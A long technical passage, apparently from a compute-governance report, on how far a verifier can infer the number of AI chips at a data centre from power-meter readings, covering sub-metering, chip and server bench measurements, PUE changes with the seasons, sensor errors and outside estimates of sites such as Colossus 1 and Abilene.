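Other entries in the same dataset show how widely computing per megawatt can vary. The figures for two of the sites come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*.

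| Site | AI chips | IT power | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu | Four types, Huawei and Nvidia | 197 MW | 53,000 | 270 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Colossus 2 | B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 1,400 |

Lake Mariner needs 7 per cent more electrical power than Wuhu but has 5.5 times the computing power, with fewer chips. These ratios come from data sheets and inferred chip types, not measurements at the sites, but they are still a fair guide to how far wrong a verifier could go by treating megawatts as a measure of computing.

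### AI chips and everything else

A site's ordinary computers, which the operator doesn't have to declare, also add to the power reading. Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones, and Epoch AI sees the cooling capacity typical of AI work in only two. If the whole campus shares one grid meter, the reading includes the third zone's power draw as well.

A verifier can't use published averages to work out how much of a site's power goes to equipment other than AI chips. Epoch AI attributes about 40 per cent of an AI data centre's peak power to its AI chips. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives 50 to 60 per cent of total energy for the very large sites that cloud companies run. Brookings counts whole servers instead of chips, and puts them at about 60 per cent of electricity in data centres generally and 75 per cent in large ones built for AI. These figures differ partly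 because they measure different things at different kinds of site. But at a 100 MW site, the difference between 40 and 60 per cent is 20 MW, which is the rated power of more than 28,000 H100s.

If the example site has 40 MW of ordinary servers and storage in addition to its 100,000 H100s, its IT equipment should draw 167.5 MW at full load. A verifier who knows the other equipment's draw to within 10 per cent can only place it between 36 and 44 MW. If it is 36 MW, the operator could run about 3,100 undeclared H100s and their servers without exceeding the expected total. If it is 44 MW, an honest site would draw 4 MW more than expected, and its operator would come under suspicion. To reduce the uncertainty to 1,000 H100s, the verifier would have to know the other equipment's draw to within about 3 per cent.

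It would be hard to state the load accurately for equipment whose power draw depends on how people use it, and harder if the equipment has several owners. Epoch AI notes that a data centre can run many workloads in parallel or be partitioned across users. A landlord may not know what its tenants' machines are doing, and could unintentionally misstate their load.

The uncertainty in the chip count grows with the size of the other load rather than the number of AI chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s on a cloud campus with 400 MW of other equipment is much harder to check than the example site. A 10% error in estimating that other load is 40 MW, enough to power about 31,000 H100s, or about three times the declared number.

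AI chips can also do non-AI work, such as simulating the weather or the behaviour of molecules, and the same number of chips may draw a different amount of power when they do. The verifier then needs a load level for each kind of job as well as for each type of chip.

### Putting the loads on separate meters

The most direct remedy is sub-metering, because each extra meter gives the verifier another equation. If the 40 MW of other equipment has its own meter, the verifier can measure its draw instead of estimating it. A meter accurate to 0.5 per cent reduces the uncertainty in the AI chips' draw from 4 MW to 0.2 MW, or from about 3,100 H100s to about 160.

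The new meter still leaves some doubt, because it measures how much power the other equipment draws but can't identify that equipment. If someone connected undeclared AI servers to that circuit, its reading would rise, but the verifier would need an independent estimate of the normal reading to recognise the increase. The operator would therefore have to declare the ordinary equipment too, and the estimate of its draw would have its own 10 per cent error.

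Finer metering helps with this, because AI servers draw a lot of power in a small space. A rack with four H100 servers can draw about 41 kW, and a GB200 rack more than 130 kW. Brookings notes that chips in AI servers use two to four times as many watts as conventional ones. In a hall of ordinary servers, a rack that draws far more than its neighbours would be worth inspecting first. Empty racks are even easier to check, since they should draw nothing. At Horinger, Epoch AI assumes about 76 per cent of rack capacity is in use, so almost a quarter of the rack meters there ought to read zero.

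Rack meters still can't distinguish extra chips from a heavier load, but they make an extra server easier to notice than a site meter does. The server can increase a four-server rack's reading by up to 25 per cent, but it increases the site's reading by less than 0.01 per cent. It also has to fit into the rack, where a visitor could see it.

Many rack distribution units already contain meters, but the operator owns them. The verifier would have to test these meters or install others, and protect them from tampering. Fitting sensors to individual chips would take much more work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that making enough sensors for the world's AI chips, then in the low millions, could take many months or a couple of years. The number of chips has grown since then, with Broadcom shipping about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

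An operator could also keep AI chips and other computers in separate halls or buildings. Scher and Thiergart advise against mixing them so that, in an emergency, a government could cut the power to the AI chips without shutting down other important services. Separation would also give power accounting a much clearer measurement of the AI chips' power draw.

For a new site, the extra cost may be small, because AI chips need heavier power and cooling equipment than ordinary servers anyway. At an existing site, the operator might have to rewire halls and move machines that customers are using.

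Any hall of AI chips would still contain switches and management computers. At the GB200 design's ratio, these draw about 18 MW for 100,000 H100s. A 10 per cent error in that figure would hide the draw of 1,400 more H100s.

Keeping each generation of chips in its own building would deal with the problem of mixed chips. Operators already do this to some extent, because they open buildings in stages and fill them with the chips they can get at the time. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to hold Ascend 950s, while the existing ones hold 910Bs and 910Cs. But some future sites will still mix generations. Epoch AI now projects that QTS's site in Cedar Rapids will hold about 197,000 Rubin chips and 202,000 B300s, and a single meter for the whole site would not show how much power each type draws.

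### Asking the operator for more numbers

A single meter can test only the sum of the power figures an operator declares. The operator could declare, hour by hour, how much power each type of chip draws and how much goes to everything else. This would be cheaper than installing more meters and would give the verifier a value for every unknown, but all the values would come from the party under suspicion.

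Detailed declarations are more useful if the verifier can check some of the entries. An inspector might put a temporary meter on one randomly chosen row of servers and compare an hour's readings with what the operator declared. The operator would then have to keep every entry accurate, because any of them could be checked. However, the verifier would also learn more about how busy each part of the site is, which a company may want to keep private.

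When a data centre has mixed hardware, its operator can hide work even in a declaration that accounts for every server. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers, though it concerns declared computation rather than chip counts. In the time available, one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the other can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator might declare 100 operations of each job, as if each server had done the job it is worse at, when the servers had really done 200 of each. Half the work would be missing from the declaration. Baker and colleagues propose accepting only declarations that assign jobs to servers efficiently, which an honest operator has good reason to do anyway. Applying that rule to thousands of old and new chips would require knowing how well each type does each job.

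### Splitting one signal by its shape

Engineers can also divide a single meter's reading among the devices behind it, using a method called *non-intrusive load monitoring*. It is best known for its use in houses, where software can recognise a kettle in the household total because the reading rises by a couple of kilowatts when the kettle switches on and falls by the same amount when it switches off. The advantage for a verifier is that the method might need only one fast meter and no new wiring.

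This is much harder in a data centre, where one H100 server accounts for 10 kW of a 153 MW reading and is one of thousands of identical servers. The verifier can hope to separate only large blocks of equipment that behave differently. Suppose the AI chips are all training one model, and their servers' draw drops by 40 per cent whenever they pause to exchange data, while the 40 MW of other equipment stays steady. If the IT load then swings by 51 MW, the AI servers must draw 127.5 MW at their peak (51 ÷ 0.4), however much the other equipment uses.

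But the estimate depends on the 40 per cent figure being accurate. If the true drop is 38 per cent, the same swing means that the AI servers draw 134 MW. The difference of nearly 7 MW is equivalent to more than 5,000 H100s and exceeds the 4 MW of doubt that the method was supposed to remove. The power draw of undeclared chips on a steady job would not swing at all, so the software would count them as other equipment. Fast readings can also reduce the operator's privacy by revealing more about its jobs than a monthly total would.

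Instead of guessing the declared AI chips' load level, the verifier could ask the operator to switch them off for a few minutes. This would interrupt 100,000 chips, but the meter reading would fall by roughly what they and their cooling had been drawing, which would show their load level at that moment. The remaining draw would come from the other equipment and any undeclared chips still running. To tell those apart, the verifier would again have to know what the 40 MW should be.

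### Work on AI chips that isn't AI

Baker and colleagues separately list options for AI chips that do non-AI work. The operator could move the work to chips that are not specialised for AI, such as CPUs. The AI chips' power draw would then be easier to interpret, but the other chips would draw more. On a shared meter, this replaces one unknown with another, and the job may use more electricity on CPUs. The operator could instead do the same task with a neural network, so that the verifier can check it like any other AI workload. This may work for some weather forecasting, but not for an engineer who needs a conventional simulation.

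With the operator's help, the verifier could also check the non-AI work using a procedure similar to those that re-run parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. Someone would have to develop a procedure for each important kind of non-AI work. It may be easier to classify a job as non-AI from its code, its pattern of data movement or the layout of the cluster, though the operator may not want to show the code. If the work isn't secret, such as a public weather forecast, the operator could let the verifier inspect it. This is the easiest option, but the least likely to be available for military or commercial simulations.

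All of these help the verifier find out what declared chips are doing, but none of them counts the chips, so they help with power accounting only indirectly. If a verifier has established that 20,000 of the declared H100s are running a weather model, it can get their load level from a test run on trusted hardware, as for any declared job. That removes one unknown but leaves the other equipment as uncertain as before.

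### How much mixing is too much

Some mixing is harmless even with a single meter. If the example site had only 2 MW of other equipment, a 10 per cent error in that figure would be 0.2 MW, or the power draw of about 160 H100s. Errors in the PUE and server overhead would matter far more. Similarly, if 1,000 A100s among 100,000 H100s were idle, they would leave only 0.8 MW of room in the IT load for undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart call the comparison "difficult" at mixed sites, which overstates the problem for sites like these.

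The comparison fails at a site with a large mixed load and only one meter. At Wuhu, two fleets that differ by more than 70 per cent in chip count and more than 80 per cent in computing power would draw almost the same power. On a large cloud campus, the uncertainty in the ordinary servers' power draw can exceed the total draw of the declared AI chips. A better meter in the same place would not help in either case.

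With a separate meter for each chip type and for the other equipment, both sites become ordinary cases for power accounting. The verifier still has to account for load levels, and someone has to confirm that the equipment behind each meter is what the operator says it is. Some sites are already close to this without rewiring. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI computing at Lake Mariner comes from one type of TPU, and that all of it at Meta's site in Aiken comes from B300s. If those estimates are right and there is little other equipment, a verifier could learn much more from a single meter at either site than at Wuhu.

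## Bench measurements of what AI chips and servers draw

Even where each type of chip has its own meter, the verifier has to predict how much power the declared chips should draw, and data sheets give only their maximum draw. Researchers have measured what single chips and servers actually draw while running known jobs, and the results show how far off each number in the verifier's formula can be. At the example site of 100,000 H100s, the verifier needs a standard error of about 1.5 per cent to detect 5,000 extra chips, and many of the errors below are larger than that.

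### Where a chip's power goes

A chip uses power to perform operations and move data, and loses some through leakage. Baker and colleagues list what affects each amount. The energy for an operation depends on the length of the numbers and, to a lesser extent, on their values. The power used to move data depends on how many operations the job performs on each piece of data it fetches. Leakage depends on how well the chip can shut off the parts the job isn't using.

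Clock speed also affects power draw, and a chip slows its clock when it reaches its power limit or gets too hot. Cooling equipment and the weather can therefore affect the draw. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, whose speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

### Idle chips and servers

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an idle H100 on Kestrel, a US supercomputer, drew 72.5 watts, about a tenth of its rated power. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight kinds of AI hardware, puts an idle H100 at about 20 per cent of rated power, or 140 watts. That chip was idling between two stages of a job, so it may still have had a model loaded. Across 100,000 chips, the two figures differ by nearly 7 MW.

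The rest of an idle server uses more power than its AI chips. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that an idle server with eight H100s drew 1.86 kW. At the Kestrel figure, the chips would account for less than 0.6 kW of that. Idle undeclared chips are therefore somewhat easier to detect than they would be from their own power draw alone. At a PUE of 1.2, 10,000 idle H100s and their servers would add 2.8 MW at the grid connection, but this is still too little to detect at the example site.

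### Servers in training

Latif and colleagues ran their server at Brookhaven National Laboratory and took readings every minute from the power distribution unit in its rack. They trained the image classifier ResNet and the language model Llama 2, then ran stress tests designed to draw as much power as possible.

| Job on eight H100s | Median draw | Share of the 10.2 kW rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (idle) | 1.86 kW | 18% |
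| ResNet, 512 images at a time | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| ResNet, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, AI chips only | 7.97 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, AI chips and CPUs | 8.43 kW | 83% |

The highest single reading was 8.48 kW, 17 per cent below the rating. The server's other parts probably account for the gap, because H100s on Kestrel averaged a peak of 696 watts in a stress test, almost exactly their rated power. If the Brookhaven chips also ran at their rated power, they used about 5.6 kW and the other parts used 2.9 kW, less than the 4.6 kW the server's rating allows for them. The server overhead would then be about 1.5, not 1.82. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) also suggests an overhead below 1.82, because it attributes more than 60 per cent of a server's energy during inference to the AI chips.

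A verifier running a ceiling test would leave room for far fewer undeclared chips by using a server's measured maximum power instead of its rated power. At the rated 10.2 kW per server, the example site's ceiling for IT load is 127.5 MW. That is enough for 16,100 servers training Llama 2 at 7.92 kW each, so the operator could add about 29,000 undeclared H100s without exceeding the ceiling. At the measured maximum of 8.48 kW per server, the operator could add only about 7,000. But Latif and colleagues tested only one server, and they point out that CPUs, memory and fans differ between manufacturers, so the verifier would have to measure the server model the operator uses.

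*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) combines Brookhaven measurements with data from a cloud company. The highest average draw for any training job was 7.79 kW, or 76 per cent of the node's rated power, which matches the share that Parshall cites. Estimates of training energy that assumed rated power were wrong by 27 to 37 per cent. A model fitted to the measurements reduced the error to about 11 per cent. That is a big improvement for forecasting electricity demand, but the error is still far too large for counting chips.

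### How much the job matters

The two ResNet runs differed only in batch size, the number of examples the server processes at once. The larger batch raised the median draw by a third and cut the total energy from 123 to 30 kilowatt-hours, because the job finished in 5 hours instead of 26. A verifier therefore cannot predict the draw if the operator declares only that it is training ResNet.

Knowing the chips' utilisation gives only limited help in estimating their power draw. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, trained language models on six kinds of chip, one chip at a time, in almost 3,000 runs. On the A100, increasing the batch size from 1 to 128 raised average utilisation from 0.4 to 28 per cent, a 70-fold increase in useful computing, but raised power only 1.6-fold, from 189 to 307 watts. With a batch size of 1, the chip still drew most of that power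 while spending much of its time waiting for data from memory.

When Enskat and Wiesner predicted the A100's power from utilisation alone, the standard deviation of the errors was 12.5 per cent of average power. Using a separate formula for each number format and batch size reduced this to 2.1 per cent. Repeated runs of the same job differed by only 1.1 per cent, so a verifier who can run the declared job on trusted hardware would get a more accurate prediction that way than from a formula. These figures come from the runs that Enskat and Wiesner used to fit the formulas, so the formulas' errors on a new job would probably be larger.

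The AI chips account for about two thirds of a busy H100 server's draw, so a 2.1 per cent error in their power causes a 1.4 per cent error in the IT load. The verifier can tolerate a total error of only 1.5 per cent, which leaves almost no room for error in the PUE or the other equipment's power.

The gap between jobs can be even wider on newer chips. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran image models on eight-chip servers at their fastest settings and read the built-in sensor of one chip in each server. The B200, rated at 1,000 watts, drew between 58 and 97 per cent of that figure, depending on the model and whether it was in training or inference. The B300, rated at 1,100 watts, drew between 36 and 95 per cent. For 100,000 B300s, the difference is 65 MW for the chips alone.

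The B300 drew least on models that break the work into many small steps, because it sat idle between them. Zand and colleagues suspect that Nvidia's software was not yet tuned for the new chip, although slow instructions from the CPU could also explain the idle time. If they are right, a software update could raise the draw of every B300 at a site, and a verifier using an old calibration would then see a large power surplus even though nobody had added a chip.

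### Reading prompts and generating text

When a language model answers a user, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. This phase is called prefill. In the next phase, decode, the chip generates the answer piece by piece, fetching the model from memory again for each piece. Golden and colleagues measured both phases with a small Llama model.

| Hardware | Idle | Reading the prompt | Generating text |
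|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 20% | 75–100% | 50–60% |
| AMD MI300 | 20% | 75–100% | 80% |
| Intel Gaudi (first generation) | 30% | 75–100% | 45–60% |
| SambaNova SN-30 | 40% | 75–100% | 75% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

All figures are shares of rated power. The Cerebras machine, whose processor takes up an entire silicon wafer, would be almost as easy to detect with a power meter when idle as when working. But part of the contrast may come from the instruments, because Golden and colleagues took the Cerebras and SambaNova readings from power distribution units, which measure the whole machine, and the Nvidia readings from the chips' own sensors. They also tested a Google TPU v5e, but its software gave no power reading.

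The ratios differ too much between makers for a verifier to apply one maker's ratios to another's chips. At Wuhu, for example, the verifier would need measurements of three Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's H20.

For a site that serves users, the verifier also has to know how the chips divide their time between reading prompts and generating answers. Suppose an H100 draws 90 per cent of its rated power when reading and 55 per cent when generating. If the verifier assumes that reading takes 20 per cent of the time and it actually takes 40 per cent, the estimate for 100,000 chips will be 4.9 MW too low. An honest operator would then appear to be running about 3,800 extra H100s. The split depends on how long users' prompts and answers are, so it can change without any decision by the operator.

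Repeating prompts in an inference test can make the measured energy too low, because serving software often stores its work on a prompt and reuses it if the same prompt comes again. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that this can understate the energy of the reading phase by more than a factor of ten. A verifier who made this mistake would underestimate the declared chips' power draw and might blame the difference on undeclared chips.

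### Power caps

Operators lower the power limits on their chips. The computing centre that hosted the work for *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* caps its H200s at 600 watts instead of the default 700. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) report in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that Meta first planned to cap its GB200 chips, which are rated at 1,200 watts, at 960 watts and later settled on 1,020. A lower limit makes sense because, in their simulations, cutting it from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced a chip's training performance by only about 5 per cent.

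A verifier who used the rated power for Meta's chips would overestimate their maximum by 18 per cent. Chips can briefly exceed even a known power cap when a job switches rapidly between light and heavy work, because the power controls react more slowly than the job changes (*PACER*, 2026). A meter that averages over minutes would smooth out these peaks.

### Differences between identical chips

Small differences in manufacturing change how much current a chip leaks and how fast its clock can run, according to *ClusterBench* (2026). At the same power limit, a leaky chip has less power left for computing, so it may draw as much as a less leaky one but work more slowly. A verifier therefore can't infer differences in power draw from differences in speed.

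The best-known survey, *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), is about speed. It covers more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in five large computing centres, where chips of the same model differed by 8 per cent on average and a few ran up to 1.5 times slower than the median. *PRISM* (2025) is more useful for power. In a study of over 20,000 GPUs in working clusters, A100s running the same kind of calculation differed by 500 megahertz in clock speed, which corresponded to a difference of 140 watts in power draw, more than a third of the A100's 400-watt rating.

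Measuring the same chips for longer does not remove these differences. *PAL* (2024) reports that slow chips stay slow from day to day, and that temperature and cooling explain only part of the variation. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), readings from a single H100 or H200 varied by less than 5 per cent, but readings differed noticeably from one specimen to another.

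Random differences between chips largely average out across a large data centre. If the draw of individual chips has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the average over 100,000 independent chips has a standard deviation of 0.03 per cent, equivalent to the draw of about 30 H100s. Calibrating on only a few chips is a larger source of error. If the verifier measures the eight chips in one trusted server and multiplies their average by the declared chip count, the average has a standard error of 3.5 per cent, which carries over to the estimate for the whole data centre. A sample of 100 chips would reduce the error to 1 per cent, provided the operator didn't choose them and they didn't all come from one unusual production batch.

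The 10 per cent figure may be too high for whole servers. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* found that eight servers training the same model drew nearly the same power.

### The chips' own power sensors

Most of the chip readings above come from the chips' built-in sensors. Nvidia states in its documentation that readings from its nvidia-smi program are accurate to within 5 watts. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked this by connecting an external meter between the power supply and the chip. On the roughly 20 GPUs they had available, the error was usually within 5 per cent, which would be 35 watts on an H100. Some of the disagreement may have come from their meter, because its tolerance of half an amp is 4 per cent of the current they give as normal.

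Yang and colleagues also found that the sensors on the A100 and H100 measured power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. If a job's power rises and falls on a similar timescale, the sensor may repeatedly sample the peaks or repeatedly miss them. In the worst tests on an A100, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30 per cent. Yang and colleagues reduced this to below 5 per cent by inserting short delays that shifted the job relative to the sensor.

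*Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) links this finding to the energy counters in Nvidia's software, which keep a running total. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, the H200's counter agreed with the ordinary power readings to within 2 per cent, but both came from the same board, so they could share an error.

Enskat and Wiesner compared the sensor readings from two of their chips with those from external meters, and the readings rose and fell together almost perfectly. That shows the sensors can track changes in power, but not that the wattage they report is accurate. Yang and colleagues found an equally linear relationship between sensor and meter readings on chips whose sensors were off by several per cent.

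Random sensor errors should largely cancel across thousands of chips, though Yang and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. A bias shared by every sensor does not cancel. Ardestani and colleagues found that the sensors in Meta's rack power supplies consistently read higher than an oscilloscope and the meters on the power panels. They suspect that manufacturers prefer sensors to read high because a low reading could let an operator overload a circuit.

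A verifier can avoid relying on these sensors, and on readings that pass through the operator's software, by metering the server's power supply directly. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) measured a server with four H100s using a calibrated laboratory meter with a stated accuracy of 0.07 per cent of the reading plus 0.04 per cent of the measuring range.

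### Which errors shrink

The table gives the size of each error for a verifier predicting a large site's power draw. Where a figure refers to chip draw, the effect on an H100 server's total draw is about two thirds as large.

| Source of error | Size | Does it shrink across thousands of chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the server's rating as its maximum draw | 20% too high (one H100 server) | No |
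| Missing a power cap | 17% too high for H200s capped at 600 W, 18% for Meta's GB200s | No, if the cap applies to the whole site |
| Not knowing the job | Chip draw from 36 to 95% of rated power (B300) | Not if the chips share one job; partly if they run many unrelated jobs |
| Knowing only the utilisation | 12.5% of chip draw (A100) | No, for the same reason |
| Knowing utilisation, batch size and number format | 2.1% of chip draw (A100) | No, for the same reason |
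| Assuming 20% of time on reading prompts when it is 40% | About 11% of chip draw (H100, illustrative) | No |
| Differences between identical chips | 10% per chip (assumed) | Yes, to 0.03% for 100,000 chips |
| Calibrating on a few chips | 3.5% with 8 chips, 1% with 100 (same assumption) | No, only a larger sample helps |
| Built-in chip sensors | About 5% per chip | Yes for independent errors, no for a shared bias |
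| Power-supply sensors in racks | Consistently too high at Meta | No |
| Time of day | 1–2% in training speed, with an uncertain effect on power | No, but averaging over whole days helps |

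## Power records from working data centres

A bench test measures a few servers running a known job. A working site also has chips that are idle or under repair, and cooling equipment whose power draw changes with the weather. A verifier could use records from such sites to learn what load level and PUE to expect, but most public figures are outside estimates rather than meter readings.

### How much of its capacity a site uses

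Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. It puts their total facility power at 19.6 gigawatts, which is 30 per cent more, and says facility power generally exceeds IT power by 20 to 50 per cent. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

The first of these ranges is partly an assumption, because Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence about a particular site. The 30 per cent therefore depends heavily on who owns the 96 sites. Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a June 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives a wider range for data centres of all kinds. IT equipment uses 60 to 95 per cent of their energy, which means a PUE of 1.05 to 1.67.

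At 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, the example site with 100,000 H100s would draw between 92 and 122 MW, compared with 153 MW at full load. A ceiling test would therefore leave room for another 31 to 61 MW, enough to run 20,000 to 40,000 undeclared H100s at full power.

The 60 to 80 per cent range fits the bench measurements. The H100 server that Latif and colleagues tested drew 78 per cent of its rating while training Llama 2, so a site full of such servers would average close to 80 per cent only if they trained almost continuously. But the range is a share of capacity, which can exceed the declared chips' maximum draw because a site may have power and cooling for racks that are still empty. A verifier who applied the range to the chip count at a half-filled site would expect too little power from the installed chips.

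### Estimating a site's power from outside

Epoch AI's analysts start by looking for cooling units, backup generators and a substation in satellite images. They also search local permit records. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators usually need a permit that lists the number and size of their generators. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls short.

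Where the analysts don't know the number of chips, they work from the cooling equipment:

> IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
>
> Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also have to remove. Epoch AI estimates each unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. It fitted this relationship to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

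One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implies a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two figures agree closely, but both describe how much heat the towers can remove, and the servers inside may produce much less.

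Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it compared the model's estimates with estimates made another way, such as from the number of chips, and the model's were between 77 and 118 per cent of those. It had tuned the model on the same reference data, so the errors would probably be larger at new sites. With product specifications alone, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction.

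Epoch AI's overall margin of error is a factor of 1.4 for 80 per cent of its estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard error is about 26 per cent. An estimate this accurate would reliably reveal extra chips at the example site only if the operator had roughly doubled the number of chips there.

The method can also produce large errors when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model can't estimate their power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

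### Estimates that later information tested

Colossus 1 in Memphis is the best site for comparing power with a disclosed chip count. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the site's IT power at 340 MW, and earlier reports add up to 230,000 chips. In May 2026 Anthropic, which had agreed to use the whole site, reported more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips.

These numbers agree well, but they aren't independent. The earlier chip count came partly from Elon Musk, whose company owned the chips. Epoch AI's power figure also seems to be derived from the chip count, since it rises by about 1.4 kW per chip from the first 25,000 chips to 200,000. The comparison therefore mainly tests that multiplier. Anthropic's figures give 1.36 kW per chip and Epoch AI's give 1.48 for the final mix of chips, a difference of 8 per cent, but both of Anthropic's figures are minimums. Epoch AI also has to assume that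 the 300 MW excludes cooling. If it includes cooling at a PUE of 1.2, the IT power could be as low as 250 MW, and the 340 MW estimate would be 36 per cent too high.

An estimate of the same site's power from its cooling equipment alone was much less precise. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists report, gives Epoch AI's range as about 200 to 500 MW.

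FAS also quotes a May 2025 announcement by the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, that the site was receiving 150 MW. Epoch AI's timeline shows 278 MW of IT equipment installed by then. A verifier reading only the grid meter would have seen little more than half the power the chips could use. On-site gas turbines could have supplied the rest.

Other estimates changed after someone with inside knowledge released information. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch AI had expected Abilene to reach 600 MW on 1 April 2026. Three weeks later, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that only 200 MW was running, or about 300 MW with cooling and losses. Epoch AI moved the date to late May. In October it raised its estimate of the site's current IT power from 421 to 618 MW.

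An industry expert told Epoch AI that five ordinary data centres at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio did not hold the 129,000 H100s Epoch had attributed to them, and that a tent-like building there was not for AI. Epoch then lowered its estimate of the site's eventual computing power from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

An outside analyst can thus be right about a building's cooling but wrong about when it opened or what it contains. Satellite images are particularly weak evidence of what a building contains. FAS considers them better for tracking a site's construction than its operation, because little changes outside once the building is finished. They can help show whether a declared site has the electrical and cooling capacity for many more chips than its owner declared, but they can't replace a power meter.

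### PUE from season to season

The cooling method largely determines a site's PUE. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) gives values from about 1.1 at very large sites with advanced cooling to more than 2.0 at small or medium ones with room air conditioning. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than air cooling, so Epoch AI expects air-cooled sites to have a higher peak PUE.

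An operator can change a data centre's power draw without changing its servers. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the owner of Colossus 1 replaced its air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. If that lowered the PUE by only 0.05, the site would need 17 MW less for the same 340 MW of IT equipment. A verifier who kept using the old PUE would overestimate the power needed for the declared chips by 17 MW, enough to hide about 11,000 undeclared H100s.

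PUE varies with the weather because cooling equipment works harder on hot days, which is why Epoch AI sets the peak PUE slightly above the average. Suppose the example site has a PUE of 1.25 in summer and 1.15 in winter. At full load, it would draw nearly 13 MW more in summer, equal to the power draw of 8,300 H100s. A verifier who used the annual average of 1.20 would suspect an honest operator every summer and overlook thousands of undeclared chips every winter. An operator could therefore hide undeclared chips by running them only in the cold months.

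The load matters too, because some overheads hardly fall when the chips have less work. Transformers lose some energy whenever they are switched on, and pumps and fans may have a minimum speed. Suppose 10 MW of the example site's 25.5 MW of overhead is fixed and the rest is proportional to the IT load. When the IT load falls to 60 per cent, the overhead falls only to 19.3 MW, and the PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.25. A verifier still using 1.20 would wrongly find a surplus of 4 MW, equivalent to 2,600 H100s.

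For all of this, the verifier needs hourly readings of IT and facility power from the site itself, along with the outdoor temperature, for at least one summer and one winter. An annual average for a company or an industry is not enough. Wang and colleagues note that large data centres typically already have this sub-metering. However, the operator owns the meters and could make the PUE look higher than it is by having the IT meters read low.

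### Swings that grid operators notice

Training can change a data centre's draw by many megawatts within a second. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that draw could change by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused to save their progress or wait for data from one another, or when a whole job started or stopped. It trained the largest of these models, Llama 3.1 405B, on up to 16,000 H100s. Servers for that many H100s draw at most about 20 MW, so a swing of that size means that nearly all the chips changed what they were doing at the same moment.

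Grid operators have since recorded much larger changes, with a different cause. *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* (Mural, Pherwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia in July 2024 that led 60 data centres to disconnect at once. Their protective equipment switched them to their own generators, and the grid suddenly had 1,500 MW too much power. Texas's grid operator has seen a drop in demand of similar size.

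Such an event is an accidental switch-off test, in which the verifier uses the fall in the meter reading to work out how much power a load was drawing. In Virginia the average drop was 25 MW per site. But Maksimov points out that engineers usually have to study these events with recordings taken near the data centres rather than at them, because most large loads have no real-time monitoring available to the grid operator. The drop also includes everything that switched over, from AI chips to lighting.

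The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest-level alert about computing loads on 4 May 2026. The first action it urged was for grid companies to collect detailed information about these loads. NERC wants the information to keep the grid stable, but a verifier could use some of the recorders that collect it.

Short swings in power draw have little effect on power accounting. If a 20 MW drop lasts one minute, it lowers the hourly average by only 0.3 MW, the draw of about 220 H100s. Slower changes are a bigger problem. Inference load rises and falls with the number of users over the day, and operators can move work between sites when electricity is expensive. A site's monthly average may therefore rise by several per cent because the company moved a job there from another site, even if it added no chips.

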